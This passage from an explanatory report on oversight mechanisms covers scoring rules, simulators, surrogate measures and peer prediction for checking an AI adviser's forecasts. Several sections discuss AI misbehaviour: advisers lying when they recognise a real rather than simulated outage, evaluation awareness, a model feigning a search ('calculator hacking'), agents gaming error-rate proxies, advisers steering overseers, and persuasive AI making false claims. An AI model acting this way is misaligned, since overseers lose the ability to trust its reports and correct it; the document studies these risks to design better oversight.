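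Peer comparison can still be worth using where checks are very expensive or impossible. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates such schemes from 0 (no better than paying at random) to 1 (as good as checking every task). *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and reports that it resists deception without correct answers to compare against.

### Letting two advisers choose the tests

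The overseer could run thousands of tests on a patch but may not know which ones matter. A single adviser rewarded for a short list could leave out a crucial test, so Hudson and colleagues use two advisers.

In their "second opinion" mechanism, the first adviser proposes a set of tests and the second may add to it. Both benefit from keeping their own list short, but if the additions change the judge's decision, the first adviser pays the second a large penalty. Write S for a list's simplicity, which is 1 for an empty list and 0 for the longest one allowed. The first adviser receives

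2 × S(first list) − S(second list),

minus 4 if the decision changed. The second adviser receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose the limit is 20 tests and only three of them bear on the decision. If the first adviser lists all three and the second repeats them, each list has a simplicity of 0.85 and the first adviser earns 0.85. If the first adviser leaves one out and the second doesn't notice, the first earns 0.90. But the second adviser gains by restoring the missing test, which leaves the first with 1.80 − 0.85 − 4 = −3.05. Adding a test that changes nothing would lower the second adviser's reward by 0.05. In equilibrium, the first adviser gives the shortest list that no further test could overturn, and the second repeats it. Another version lets the first adviser answer a challenge with more tests, so that a misleading addition doesn't win.

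Hudson and colleagues tried this on short programming problems. They gave a language model two candidate solutions to each problem, and it proposed tests to tell them apart. All the solutions passed at least half of a standard set of tests, so even the faulty ones looked plausible. A weaker model then used only the proposed tests, not the code, to judge which solution was better.

When Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, a plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge then made worse decisions. Prompts that described the two-adviser scoring led to better decisions than the ordinary prompts, with fewer tests. These prompts only described the game, and no second adviser issued a challenge. The researchers also used the scoring to train eight open models. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and the judge's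 accuracy fell significantly for only one. Medium-sized models gained the most, because the largest could already do the task and the smallest failed to learn it.

In debate, a related method, AI systems argue before a judge. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported that training with debate reduces reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score by unintended means, and Elasky and colleagues reported that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models. The advisers in the second-opinion mechanism can only choose tests, which leaves them less room for misleading arguments. But they challenge only the omissions they know about, and two copies of one model will tend to miss the same ones.

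### Tests and proofs

The value of a passed test as evidence depends on who chose the test. If the overseer draws 300 inputs at random from those the patch will receive in use, and the patch handles them all, the overseer can be 95% confident that the patch fails on fewer than 1% of inputs. That calculation doesn't hold if the adviser picked the inputs, because it may have picked ones it knew the patch could handle.

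A machine-checked proof covers every input. The adviser writes a proof that the patch has some property, for example that it never deletes a customer record, and a small, trusted program checks each step. The overseer doesn't need to penalize or trust the adviser, because a false claim has no valid proof. But the proof covers only the property as written, and only under its stated assumptions about the rest of the system. A patch that provably never deletes a record may still fail to restore the service within the hour.

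### What training on checked answers cannot guarantee

Audits deter an AI system from lying only while an audit is still possible. Developers often check a system's answers during training and then rely on it to stay honest about things that nobody can check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that this approach can't guarantee honesty. Latent knowledge here means what an AI system knows about facts that its developers can't observe.

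One of their examples is a system trained on an engineer's verdicts to say whether code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the system can fit the training data equally well by reporting what it believes about the code or by reporting what the engineer would say. The two approaches differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which are the ones that matter most.

The theorem assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method evaluates only behaviour and doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well in training. Under those conditions, training may produce either the system that imitates the engineer or an honest one, so an honest system is possible but not guaranteed. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of systems and use the findings to favour honest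 ones.

A second, harsher theorem shows that if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs as well as possible in all conditions will imitate the engineer. The theorem assumes that the answers affect nothing except the reward, so it doesn't directly apply to forecasts that decide which action the overseer takes, but the danger there is similar. If engineers check the backup site by reading a status page that is sometimes wrong in a predictable way, the adviser earns the most reward by predicting what the page will show.

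Neither theorem contradicts the results on scoring rules. Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule rewards a full set of probabilities in the same situation where the adviser gives them, whereas they want a system that gives its honest best guess when no reward is at stake. An overseer that continues to run its lottery will sometimes observe what a switch does, so it can keep rewarding honest forecasts of it.

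### From verified facts to a probability

Checking facts can greatly reduce the cost of verifying an average forecast. Confirming the forecast of 0.10 for the backup site to within a standard error of 0.05 took 36 switches and $252,000. Suppose the overseer is certain that a switch fails without yesterday's data. It can then have an engineer look for the data in 80 outages, for $4,000, to estimate how often the data is there. It can also test the switch only when the data is present. The switch then works half the time, so each test costs $3,000 instead of $7,000, and five tests are enough. Multiplying how often the data is there by how often the switch works with it gives the overall chance with a standard error of about 0.05, for a total of $19,000.

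The saving disappears if the overseer wants to know what to do on a night when the engineer has just confirmed that the data is there. The overseer then needs to estimate the 0.50, and five switches give a standard error of 0.22. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 100 switches and $300,000. Two advisers could agree on every checkable fact and still give the switch chances of 0.50 and 0.90 on such a night. If the second is right, the overseer should switch instead of restarting, but inspecting the site further won't show which adviser is right.

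## How to test untaken actions in a simulator

Running a copy of the backup site might settle how well a switch works on a night when the data is there, which inspecting the site can't do. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes such a copy, called a digital twin. Engineers take snapshots of the affected machines, start them in a private cloud, and try recovery actions there instead of on the live system. *SREGym* (2026) points out that records of past outages are no substitute because nobody can use them to try out a fix.

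The company loses only some computing time when a switch fails in a simulator. The overseer can run all three actions a thousand times each and score every row of the table directly. It doesn't have to divide any score by a small probability, so the payments stay small. Full support costs almost nothing in the simulator, compared with $80 per outage with the 3% lottery.

### What simulated scores reward

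The quadratic rule gives an adviser the best expected score for reporting the probabilities of whatever process produces the outcomes. If a switch works 30% of the time in the simulator and 10% in reality, an adviser that knows both figures and is scored on simulator outcomes does best by reporting 30%.

| Reported chance for the switch | Expected score in the simulator | Expected score in reality |
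|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

An adviser scored in the simulator does best by reporting the simulator's value, 0.30. If it is paid $100 a point, it would lose $8 by telling the truth. A million more runs would only measure the simulator's value more precisely, and paying more per point would increase the loss from honesty.

This error is harmless if the overseer only wants to choose an action, because the restart still looks best. But if rollbacks worked 85% of the time in the simulator, the adviser would report 0.85, and the company would roll back every time, losing an expected $1,000 per outage.

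Mixing in a few real results hardly helps. If simulated scores carry 99% of the weight and real ones 1%, the best report is 0.298. It is better to ask the adviser both what the simulator will show and what would really happen. The overseer scores the answer about reality only against real results, so the overseer still needs the lottery for that answer. A large difference between the two answers shows where the adviser thinks the simulator is wrong.

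A simulator's errors also become more common when a system learns to exploit them. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) describes an agent trained entirely inside a simulator. The researchers replayed its recorded actions in an executable version of the same tasks. After 30 training updates, 37 of every 1,024 attempts succeeded only in the simulator. After 75 updates, 131 did, while the number that succeeded only in the executable version stayed between 8 and 12. A simulator that is accurate for ordinary actions may therefore be much less accurate for actions an AI system picked because they did well in it.

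### Correcting the simulator with real tests

The doubly robust estimator uses real results to correct a model's predictions, and a simulator can serve as the model. For the switch, the method works like this:

1. Simulate a switch in every recorded outage and average the results.
2. Hold a small lottery, and switch for real when it selects the switch.
3. For each real switch, subtract the simulated result for the same outage from the real one.
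4. Add the average difference to the average from step 1.

If simulated switches work 30% of the time, and real switches succeed 20 percentage points less often than the same switches in simulation, the estimated success rate for real switches is 10%. This correction cancels the simulator's bias, however large it is, but the simulator has to start from the same conditions as the real outage. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), which uses a similar correction, notes that this requirement rules out cases where nobody can fully observe the real state.

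How many real tests this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results for the same outage. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight on the simulated results, the variance of the estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n),

where n is the number of real tests and k is the number of additional simulated ones. With unlimited simulation, this becomes 1 − ρ². The table applies that factor to the tests needed for a standard error of 0.05.

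| Correlation | Real rollbacks | Real switches | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 7 | $65,000 |
| 0.6 | 54 | 23 | $215,000 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 33 | $307,000 |
| 0 | 84 | 36 | $336,000 |

The correlation has to hold outage by outage. If simulated rollbacks worked exactly 70% of the time, but their successes were unrelated to which real rollbacks worked, ρ would be zero and the simulator wouldn't reduce the number of real tests needed. Bias also limits the correlation. When each simulated switch either succeeds or fails, and 30% succeed compared with 10% in reality, ρ can't exceed 0.51. At best, such a simulator would reduce the 36 real switches to 27.

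A poor simulator can increase the number of real tests needed if the overseer counts its results in full. The difference between two unrelated results has twice the variance of one result alone, so checking the rollback would take 168 real tests instead of 84. Luo and colleagues avoid this by giving the simulator less weight as its results correlate less with real ones.

Their experiments include one simulator that matched real results closely and one that barely did. To estimate how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections, they paired 138 real drives with simulated reconstructions and added 781 more simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and matching the estimate's precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and adding simulated trials reduced the estimate's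 variance by less than 1%. They then used 50 of the 200 real trials to learn how to predict real results from simulated ones. That raised the correlation to 0.62, but it left fewer real trials for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, had a robot arm pick up objects it had mostly never seen in training. Correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 between simulated and real results reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% and over 20%, respectively. These reductions are smaller than the 1 − ρ² formula suggests, partly because the researchers give simulated results full weight and want guarantees that hold for any number of trials. When they left out one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared, because the simulator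 could distinguish hard positions from easy ones but couldn't predict the subtler differences that remained.

The overseer can correct the adviser's scores in the same way. It scores the forecast in the simulator. If it really takes the action, it also subtracts the simulated score from the real one, divides the difference by the action's probability, and adds the result. Honesty is again the best strategy. But with a 1% chance of a switch, the payment for an honest forecast of 0.10 can be anywhere from −159 to 159 points, compared with −62 to 98 without the simulator. Under a fixed payment cap, the overseer would therefore have to test more often than it would without the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes the same drawback in safety testing, where the correction triples the range a test has to allow for. The tester also has to choose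 the method before collecting data, so it can't use the correction only where the simulator turns out to help.

### How well simulated and real robots agree

Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers use world models to compare policies, the programs that control a robot. A world model is an AI system that generates video of what would happen after each of the robot's movements.

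*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance more than a new background or extra clutter. But every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, and the policies were harder to tell apart. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video.

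In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) also tested eight policies in 4,186 simulated runs and found a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies.

These figures show that a simulator can rank policies correctly, but they compare average success rates across a handful of policies, so they can't be used as values of ρ in the table above. A correct ranking may be all an overseer needs to choose an action. For example, a simulator giving 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 for the three responses to an outage would still favour the restart. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend judging a digital twin by the choices it leads to. In one of their artificial networks, choosing by simulation achieved about 99% of the possible improvement over choosing at random,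 despite imperfect forecasts.

A simulator that ranks familiar policies well may not rank new ones well. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven world models for such failures, mainly using conventional physics simulators as the reference. On two-armed tasks, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, compared with 0.94 for a rerun of the reference. The paper also examined 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because a small change sharply altered a policy's success rate. The models understated the difference in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Four models predicted an improvement,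 one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

World models often overpredict success because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. In one *MiraBench* (2026) example, the real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that this bias was greatest for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. A simulator that gives the backup site a 0.30 chance instead of 0.10 makes the same kind of error. Realistic video doesn't prevent such errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied 324,000 simulated segments and found that visual realism mattered less than following the robot's actions faithfully over long runs.

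A simulator trained on the company's own records would have a similar weakness. Those records contain thousands of restarts and hardly any switches, so the simulator would be least reliable for switching, which is the most expensive action to test.

### Predicting experiments and software failures

Language models can also simulate people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

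In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, mostly randomized experiments, and asked them to forecast the effects directly. The results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or under three percentage points for a yes/no outcome that happens half the time. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Forecasts for a few papers were much less accurate than the rest, and Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The models were less accurate where they gave wider ranges, so an overseer could use those ranges to decide where real tests would be most useful.

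Predicting one person is harder than predicting an average. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) cites a large study in which accuracy for individuals was about 0.75. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated responses too unreliable to replace human subjects and recommend combining them with human data.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write one. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates and the actual rates after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method predicted only 11 of 20 categories better than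 the simple assumption that nothing would change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked. They add that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

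Replicas of the same incident can also give different results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes reconstructions of incidents in which AI agents caused damage. For 11 incidents, a language model built a second version from the same records without seeing the first. Only six of the 11 pairs matched on whether the incident happened again. An overseer who relies on one replica of a rare failure could therefore reach a conclusion that depends on who built it.

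### When a system recognises the test

A simulator gives misleading results if the system inside it detects that the situation isn't real and behaves differently as a result. An AI agent might handle a patch carefully only in tests. An adviser might honestly forecast the simulator's results during simulated outages but lie during real ones.

Many systems can tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its behaviour came from a test, it identified 98.9% to 100% of standard tests and flagged 5.38% of real conversations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, in a majority of runs, most models considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated, although all but one more often stated that the services were real. A model may also register this possibility without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in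 Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary use, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose the overseer runs 100 simulated outages for each real one, and the adviser recognises 99 of them as simulated. Half of the outages that look real to the adviser are still simulated, so it risks a penalty if it lies in an outage that looks real. If it recognises all 100, the simulated scores don't discourage it from lying in real outages.

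More realistic simulations are harder for models to detect. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator of software tools a copy of the original code, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes running the model inside the software it would use after release. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that the task itself can also reveal a test, since models may be suspicious of high-stakes situations that are rare in ordinary use.

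The real lottery avoids this problem. The overseer collects the forecast before the draw, and the outage is real whichever action is drawn, so there is no simulation for the adviser to recognise.

### A simulator with the adviser's blind spots

If an overseer built the simulator from the same AI model as the adviser, it would repeat the adviser's mistakes. For example, if neither accounted for the upgrade to the backup site, the simulator would seem to confirm the wrong forecast of 0.10. A replica made from a fresh snapshot of the site would include the upgrade and expose the mistake.

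Using a different model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges shared errors about as much when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. None of these studies tested simulators of real systems, but they give an overseer little reason to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

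*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't require correct answers. It counts the contradictions that models share, which gives a minimum for how often they are wrong together. The count misses mistakes that are consistent with everything else the models believe, and an out-of-date belief about the backup site could easily be one. Two real switches would be much more informative. If both worked, the overseer would have good reason to doubt the 0.10 forecast, because two successes would happen only 1% of the time if it were right.

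## How to score advice against early or substitute outcomes

A real test is useful only once the result arrives, and some results take months. The company in the outage example may care less about the first hour than about whether its servers then run without trouble for a month. It could score the adviser's forecasts against something it sees sooner, such as the error rate ten minutes after the fix, or against something that exists for every action, such as ratings from a panel of engineers.

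People call both the early error rate and the panel's ratings proxies, but only the ratings remove the need to explore. If the overseer restarts the servers, the error rate ten minutes later doesn't show what it would have been after a rollback, so the overseer still needs the lottery and the weighted scores. The panel can rate all three actions without anyone taking them, so the overseer can score every row directly. But the adviser then has reason to forecast the panel's ratings, just as it would forecast a simulator's results.

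### Predicting the final outcome from early measures

Researchers call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into one prediction:

1. Collect past cases with both the early measures and the final outcome.
2. Fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measures.
3. In a new case, use the model's prediction (the surrogate index) in place of the final outcome.

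If 90% of servers with a low error rate after ten minutes have gone on to have a good month, the overseer scores advice that leads to a low reading by giving the adviser 90% of the score for a success plus 10% of the score for a failure.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters alone. The standard error was 35% smaller, because the index leaves out later chance events unrelated to the programme. In the outage example, the same reduction would cut the number of rollbacks needed to check a forecast from 84 to 36, saving $48,000.

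*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions this method needs. First, nothing unobserved may influence both the choice of action and the results. The overseer's lottery guarantees this. Second, once we know the early measures, knowing the action must not further help us predict the final outcome. Third, the early measures must predict the final outcome in the new cases the same way they did in the old ones.

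The second assumption usually means that the action affects the final outcome only through the early measures. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Zihao Chen, 2026) shows that this is not quite enough, because something unseen may affect both the early measures and the final outcome. Suppose a server's early health reading is its underlying condition, plus one point if an engineer has applied a fix. Its later health is the reading plus the underlying condition. For servers without the fix, later health is therefore twice the reading. A model fitted to those servers would predict that the fix adds two points of later health, when it adds one.

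### When the early measure improves and the outcome worsens

Suppose the overseer is choosing between two patches. Patch B keeps the error rate down by retrying failed requests, but it leaks memory, which causes crashes weeks later. The company has records only for patch A, so it fits the index to those.

| Patch | Low error rate after ten minutes | Good month if the rate is low | Good month if it is high | Good month overall | Index's prediction |
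|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 85% |

Under either patch, a good month is more likely when the error rate is low. Patch B produces a low error rate more often but leads to fewer good months, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. If an adviser has all these figures and is scored against the index, its best forecast for patch B is 0.85, and the overseer then deploys the worse patch.

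*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better early reading must go with a better final outcome, the action must improve the early reading, and cases with the same reading must do at least as well with the action as without it. Patch B fails the third condition, and the company can only find that out by running it for a month.

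*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the early measure is known to cause the final outcome. For example, a patch might improve the reading on nine of ten servers, where the reading has no effect on how the month goes. On the tenth, the patch worsens the reading, and the reading determines whether the month goes well. On average, the patch improves readings and better readings improve the month, but the patch's only effect on the month is to make it worse for the tenth server.

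### How early measures have done against long-run results

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared early and late results from Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms. An index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the day-63 results about 95% of the time. But it identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results would have justified launching. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses if most changes have no clear effect at either point.

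*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared actual revenue over 18 months with an index that predicted it from early data. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect on customers. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice, whereas using early data to predict later revenue did improve targeting.

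*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes direction between the short run and the long run. Microsoft, for instance, had looked for an experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other, and found none. The exceptions tended to involve content quality. Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's after three months.

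The experts also warned about gaming. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If a team raises day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, it no longer predicts day 60 activity. An AI agent that writes patches and is rewarded based on the ten-minute error rate could similarly game that measure by adding retries.

### Following some cases to the end

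A bad surrogate can produce very inaccurate estimates without being detected. Chen tested a surrogate index on data from an email campaign to 64,000 customers. Its estimate of the campaign's effect on purchases was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for this kind of error detected it in only 11% of trials. The check did detect the problem in data from 14 million users. But a larger sample also narrows the intervals, so they can be misleading even when the error is too small for the check to detect.

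Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, say that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". They use surrogates to make estimates from a limited number of final outcomes more precise. The simplest version is the same correction an overseer can apply to a simulator, except that the index replaces the simulated results and some tests followed to the end replace the real results.

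The overseer has to pick those tests at random, because following the earliest ones works only if nothing relevant changes over time. Chen also found that the correction becomes less reliable when the final outcome is rare. In one sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

The index is too high by 0.29 for patch B. After about 25 month-long trials, that error would be three times its standard error and easy to detect. An error of 0.05 would take roughly 840 trials to detect as clearly.

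If the final outcome is slow to arrive but takes no resources to observe, the overseer can wait for it before rewarding the adviser. The early measure can still guide decisions in the meantime, and its errors can't distort the adviser's incentives because the reward doesn't depend on that measure.

### Scoring every action against a judgement

A panel that rates all the actions reduces the incentive cost to zero, but it penalises the adviser for reporting what the panel doesn't know. The overseer wanted advice because it might contain something the engineers didn't know. Suppose the adviser has learned of the upgrade to the backup site and believes that a switch has a 0.95 chance of working, while the panel hasn't heard about the upgrade and says 0.10. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast scores 2 × 0.85² = 1.445 points less than repeating the panel's figure, or about $145 at $100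 a point.

The overseer could instead compare several advisers through peer prediction, which in its simplest version rewards agreement. Suppose the advisers all start out believing that the backup site has an even chance of being ready. Each then privately makes a different check that gives the right answer 80% of the time. An adviser whose check indicates that the site isn't ready now believes the chance is 0.20. Another adviser, if honest, will report either 0.20 or 0.80, depending on its own check. The first adviser expects that report to average 0.39, so it gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.39 instead of the 0.20 it believes.

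This hedging fades if the overseer compares the adviser with the combined view of several others who each made a separate check.

| Number of other advisers | Most profitable report for an adviser that believes 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.20 |

With 20 separate checks, the group will almost certainly find out whether the site is ready, so forecasting the group's view is nearly the same as forecasting the truth.

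Advisers can also score well by agreeing on reports that contain no real information, like students who all grade essays by length. If two advisers both report a zero chance for every action, each earns one point per action, and neither can gain by being the only one to switch to honest reports. In the example with one other adviser, honest reports from both would earn each of them about 0.45 points for the backup site.

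### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays forecasters without ever observing an outcome. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. The market has a small, fixed chance of closing after each report. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns the amount by which they moved the forecast closer to the final one. To score an average of 20 people and pay the last 10 a flat fee, the organiser would set the chance of closing at 1 in 30.

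To prevent deception, other forecasters must report between a given forecaster and the final report. In one example, a forecaster believes the probability is 0.49 but could pass for someone who believes it is 0.99. The next forecaster knows almost nothing and will believe either report. Under a logarithmic score, an honest report earns −0.693 and the false one earns about −0.055, because two confident reports that agree score better than two uncertain ones. If enough well-informed forecasters report in between, their information outweighs the lie. Each tenfold reduction in the liar's influence takes only a fixed number of additional forecasters.

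The market pays only for improvement, so forecasters who all repeat the same uninformative report earn nothing. Repeating it is still an equilibrium, but honest reporting pays more. The model doesn't include the cost of finding information, and honest reporting could lose its advantage if that cost exceeds the reward.

Honesty also requires the forecasters to share a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities and agree on what each possible piece of information would imply. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that these markets can't be truthful without a common prior. Each forecaster must also bring new information that is independent of the others' once we know the truth. Twenty copies of one AI model share a prior but don't have different information, so the market would reward them for a shared mistake.

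*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without fundamental value. It discusses a market on scientific replications that organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. That market did not test the idea, since the traders had expected it to settle on real results. Srinivasan and colleagues also say that their design needs empirical testing.

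### Settling by evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, try to settle bets using evidence instead of opinion. Traders submit evidence as well as bets, and the market closes once it has a set number of pieces of evidence. In their main example, traders bet on which of several language models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a question with its answer, and it supports the models that answer correctly. The market then draws the winner at random, with better odds for models that have more support. Traders also earn a reward for good evidence, and the reward is largest when the market is most uncertain.

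The random draw limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. At one level of randomness, a trader who holds 5 of 100 pieces of evidence can shift the probabilities by at most 0.05 in total. But a model that answers 80% of the questions wins only 62% of the time against one that answers 30%. With a tenth of that randomness, the better model wins 99% of the time, but the limit on the shift rises to 0.5. The organiser can still read the evidence directly and ignore the draw.

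Someone also has to reject false or irrelevant evidence. Hossain and colleagues rule out peer prediction for this because the checkers may also be traders, who would gain by approving only evidence that favours their bets. They instead use a language model as the judge and let traders stake money to challenge its decisions, but they acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure.

An overseer could collect evidence this way about a restart, a rollback and a switch without carrying out any of them. The forecasts would then be about what that evidence supports, which is close to what the overseer wants to know when the question is, for example, which model answers more questions correctly. The evidence about a switch would in effect be an inspection of the backup site, with the same limits.

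### What human approval measures

Approval is also a weaker measure if the adviser can talk to the people giving it, because it may persuade them to approve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved people's views on British policy questions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for hours. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

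The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was held to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

These results mean that an overseer shouldn't treat a rating as independent evidence if the rater has just had a long conversation with the adviser. If a panel's ratings moved as far as these opinions did, the adviser could raise the rollback's rating from 70 to 83, above the restart's 80.

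The study does not show that people's unaided ratings are poor. Its participants were members of the public discussing policy and charity, not engineers comparing a forecast with server logs. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that an adviser rewarded for approval would learn to mislead. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, though few overseers can wait that long.

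The overseer can reduce the risk by having the panel rate the actions before it reads the adviser's case. If the panel needs the adviser's reasons, a length limit and checks on individual claims would remove some of the advantage the adviser gains by saying more.

### Questions to ask before accepting a proxy

- Does the proxy exist for actions nobody takes? If not, the overseer still needs the lottery.
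- Could the action affect the final outcome in a way the proxy misses, as the memory leak does?
- Could something unseen affect both the proxy and the final outcome?
- Have long-run results confirmed the proxy for the same kind of action, including actions that turned out badly? Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually stop harmful experiments early, so their records contain few long-run failures.
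- Will someone follow a random share of cases to the end, and would that be enough to reveal an error large enough to change the decision?
- Could the adviser, or whoever designed the action, improve the proxy without improving the outcome?
- If the proxy is a judgement, did the judges have separate information, and did they decide before hearing from the adviser?

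## How to train and audit an adviser under such a scheme

The theorems about scoring rules describe an expert that maximises its expected score, but an AI system may not have that aim. Its developers use scores to adjust it during training, and afterwards it keeps behaving in whatever way the training reinforced, even if no one scores it. An overseer who trains an adviser therefore has to know which behaviour the score reinforces.

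### What a score teaches

Suppose an adviser's table leads the overseer to take each action with probability π, and the forecast for that action has an expected score of S. Without weighting, the adviser's expected score is the sum of π × S over all the actions. A small change to the table changes that sum by

sum of π × (change in S) + sum of (change in π) × S.

The left-hand part rewards more accurate forecasts, while the right-hand part rewards steering the overseer towards actions with high scores. Whether an adviser learns to steer depends on whether its training includes the right-hand part.

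An adviser trained on past records can't raise its score by steering the overseer, because its forecasts can't change actions that people have already taken. For example, on a record of 100 outages with 98 restarts, one rollback and one switch, the honest table averages 0.68 points. The false table that steered the overseer to the backup site averages −0.43, because 98 of the 100 results test its false forecast for the restart.

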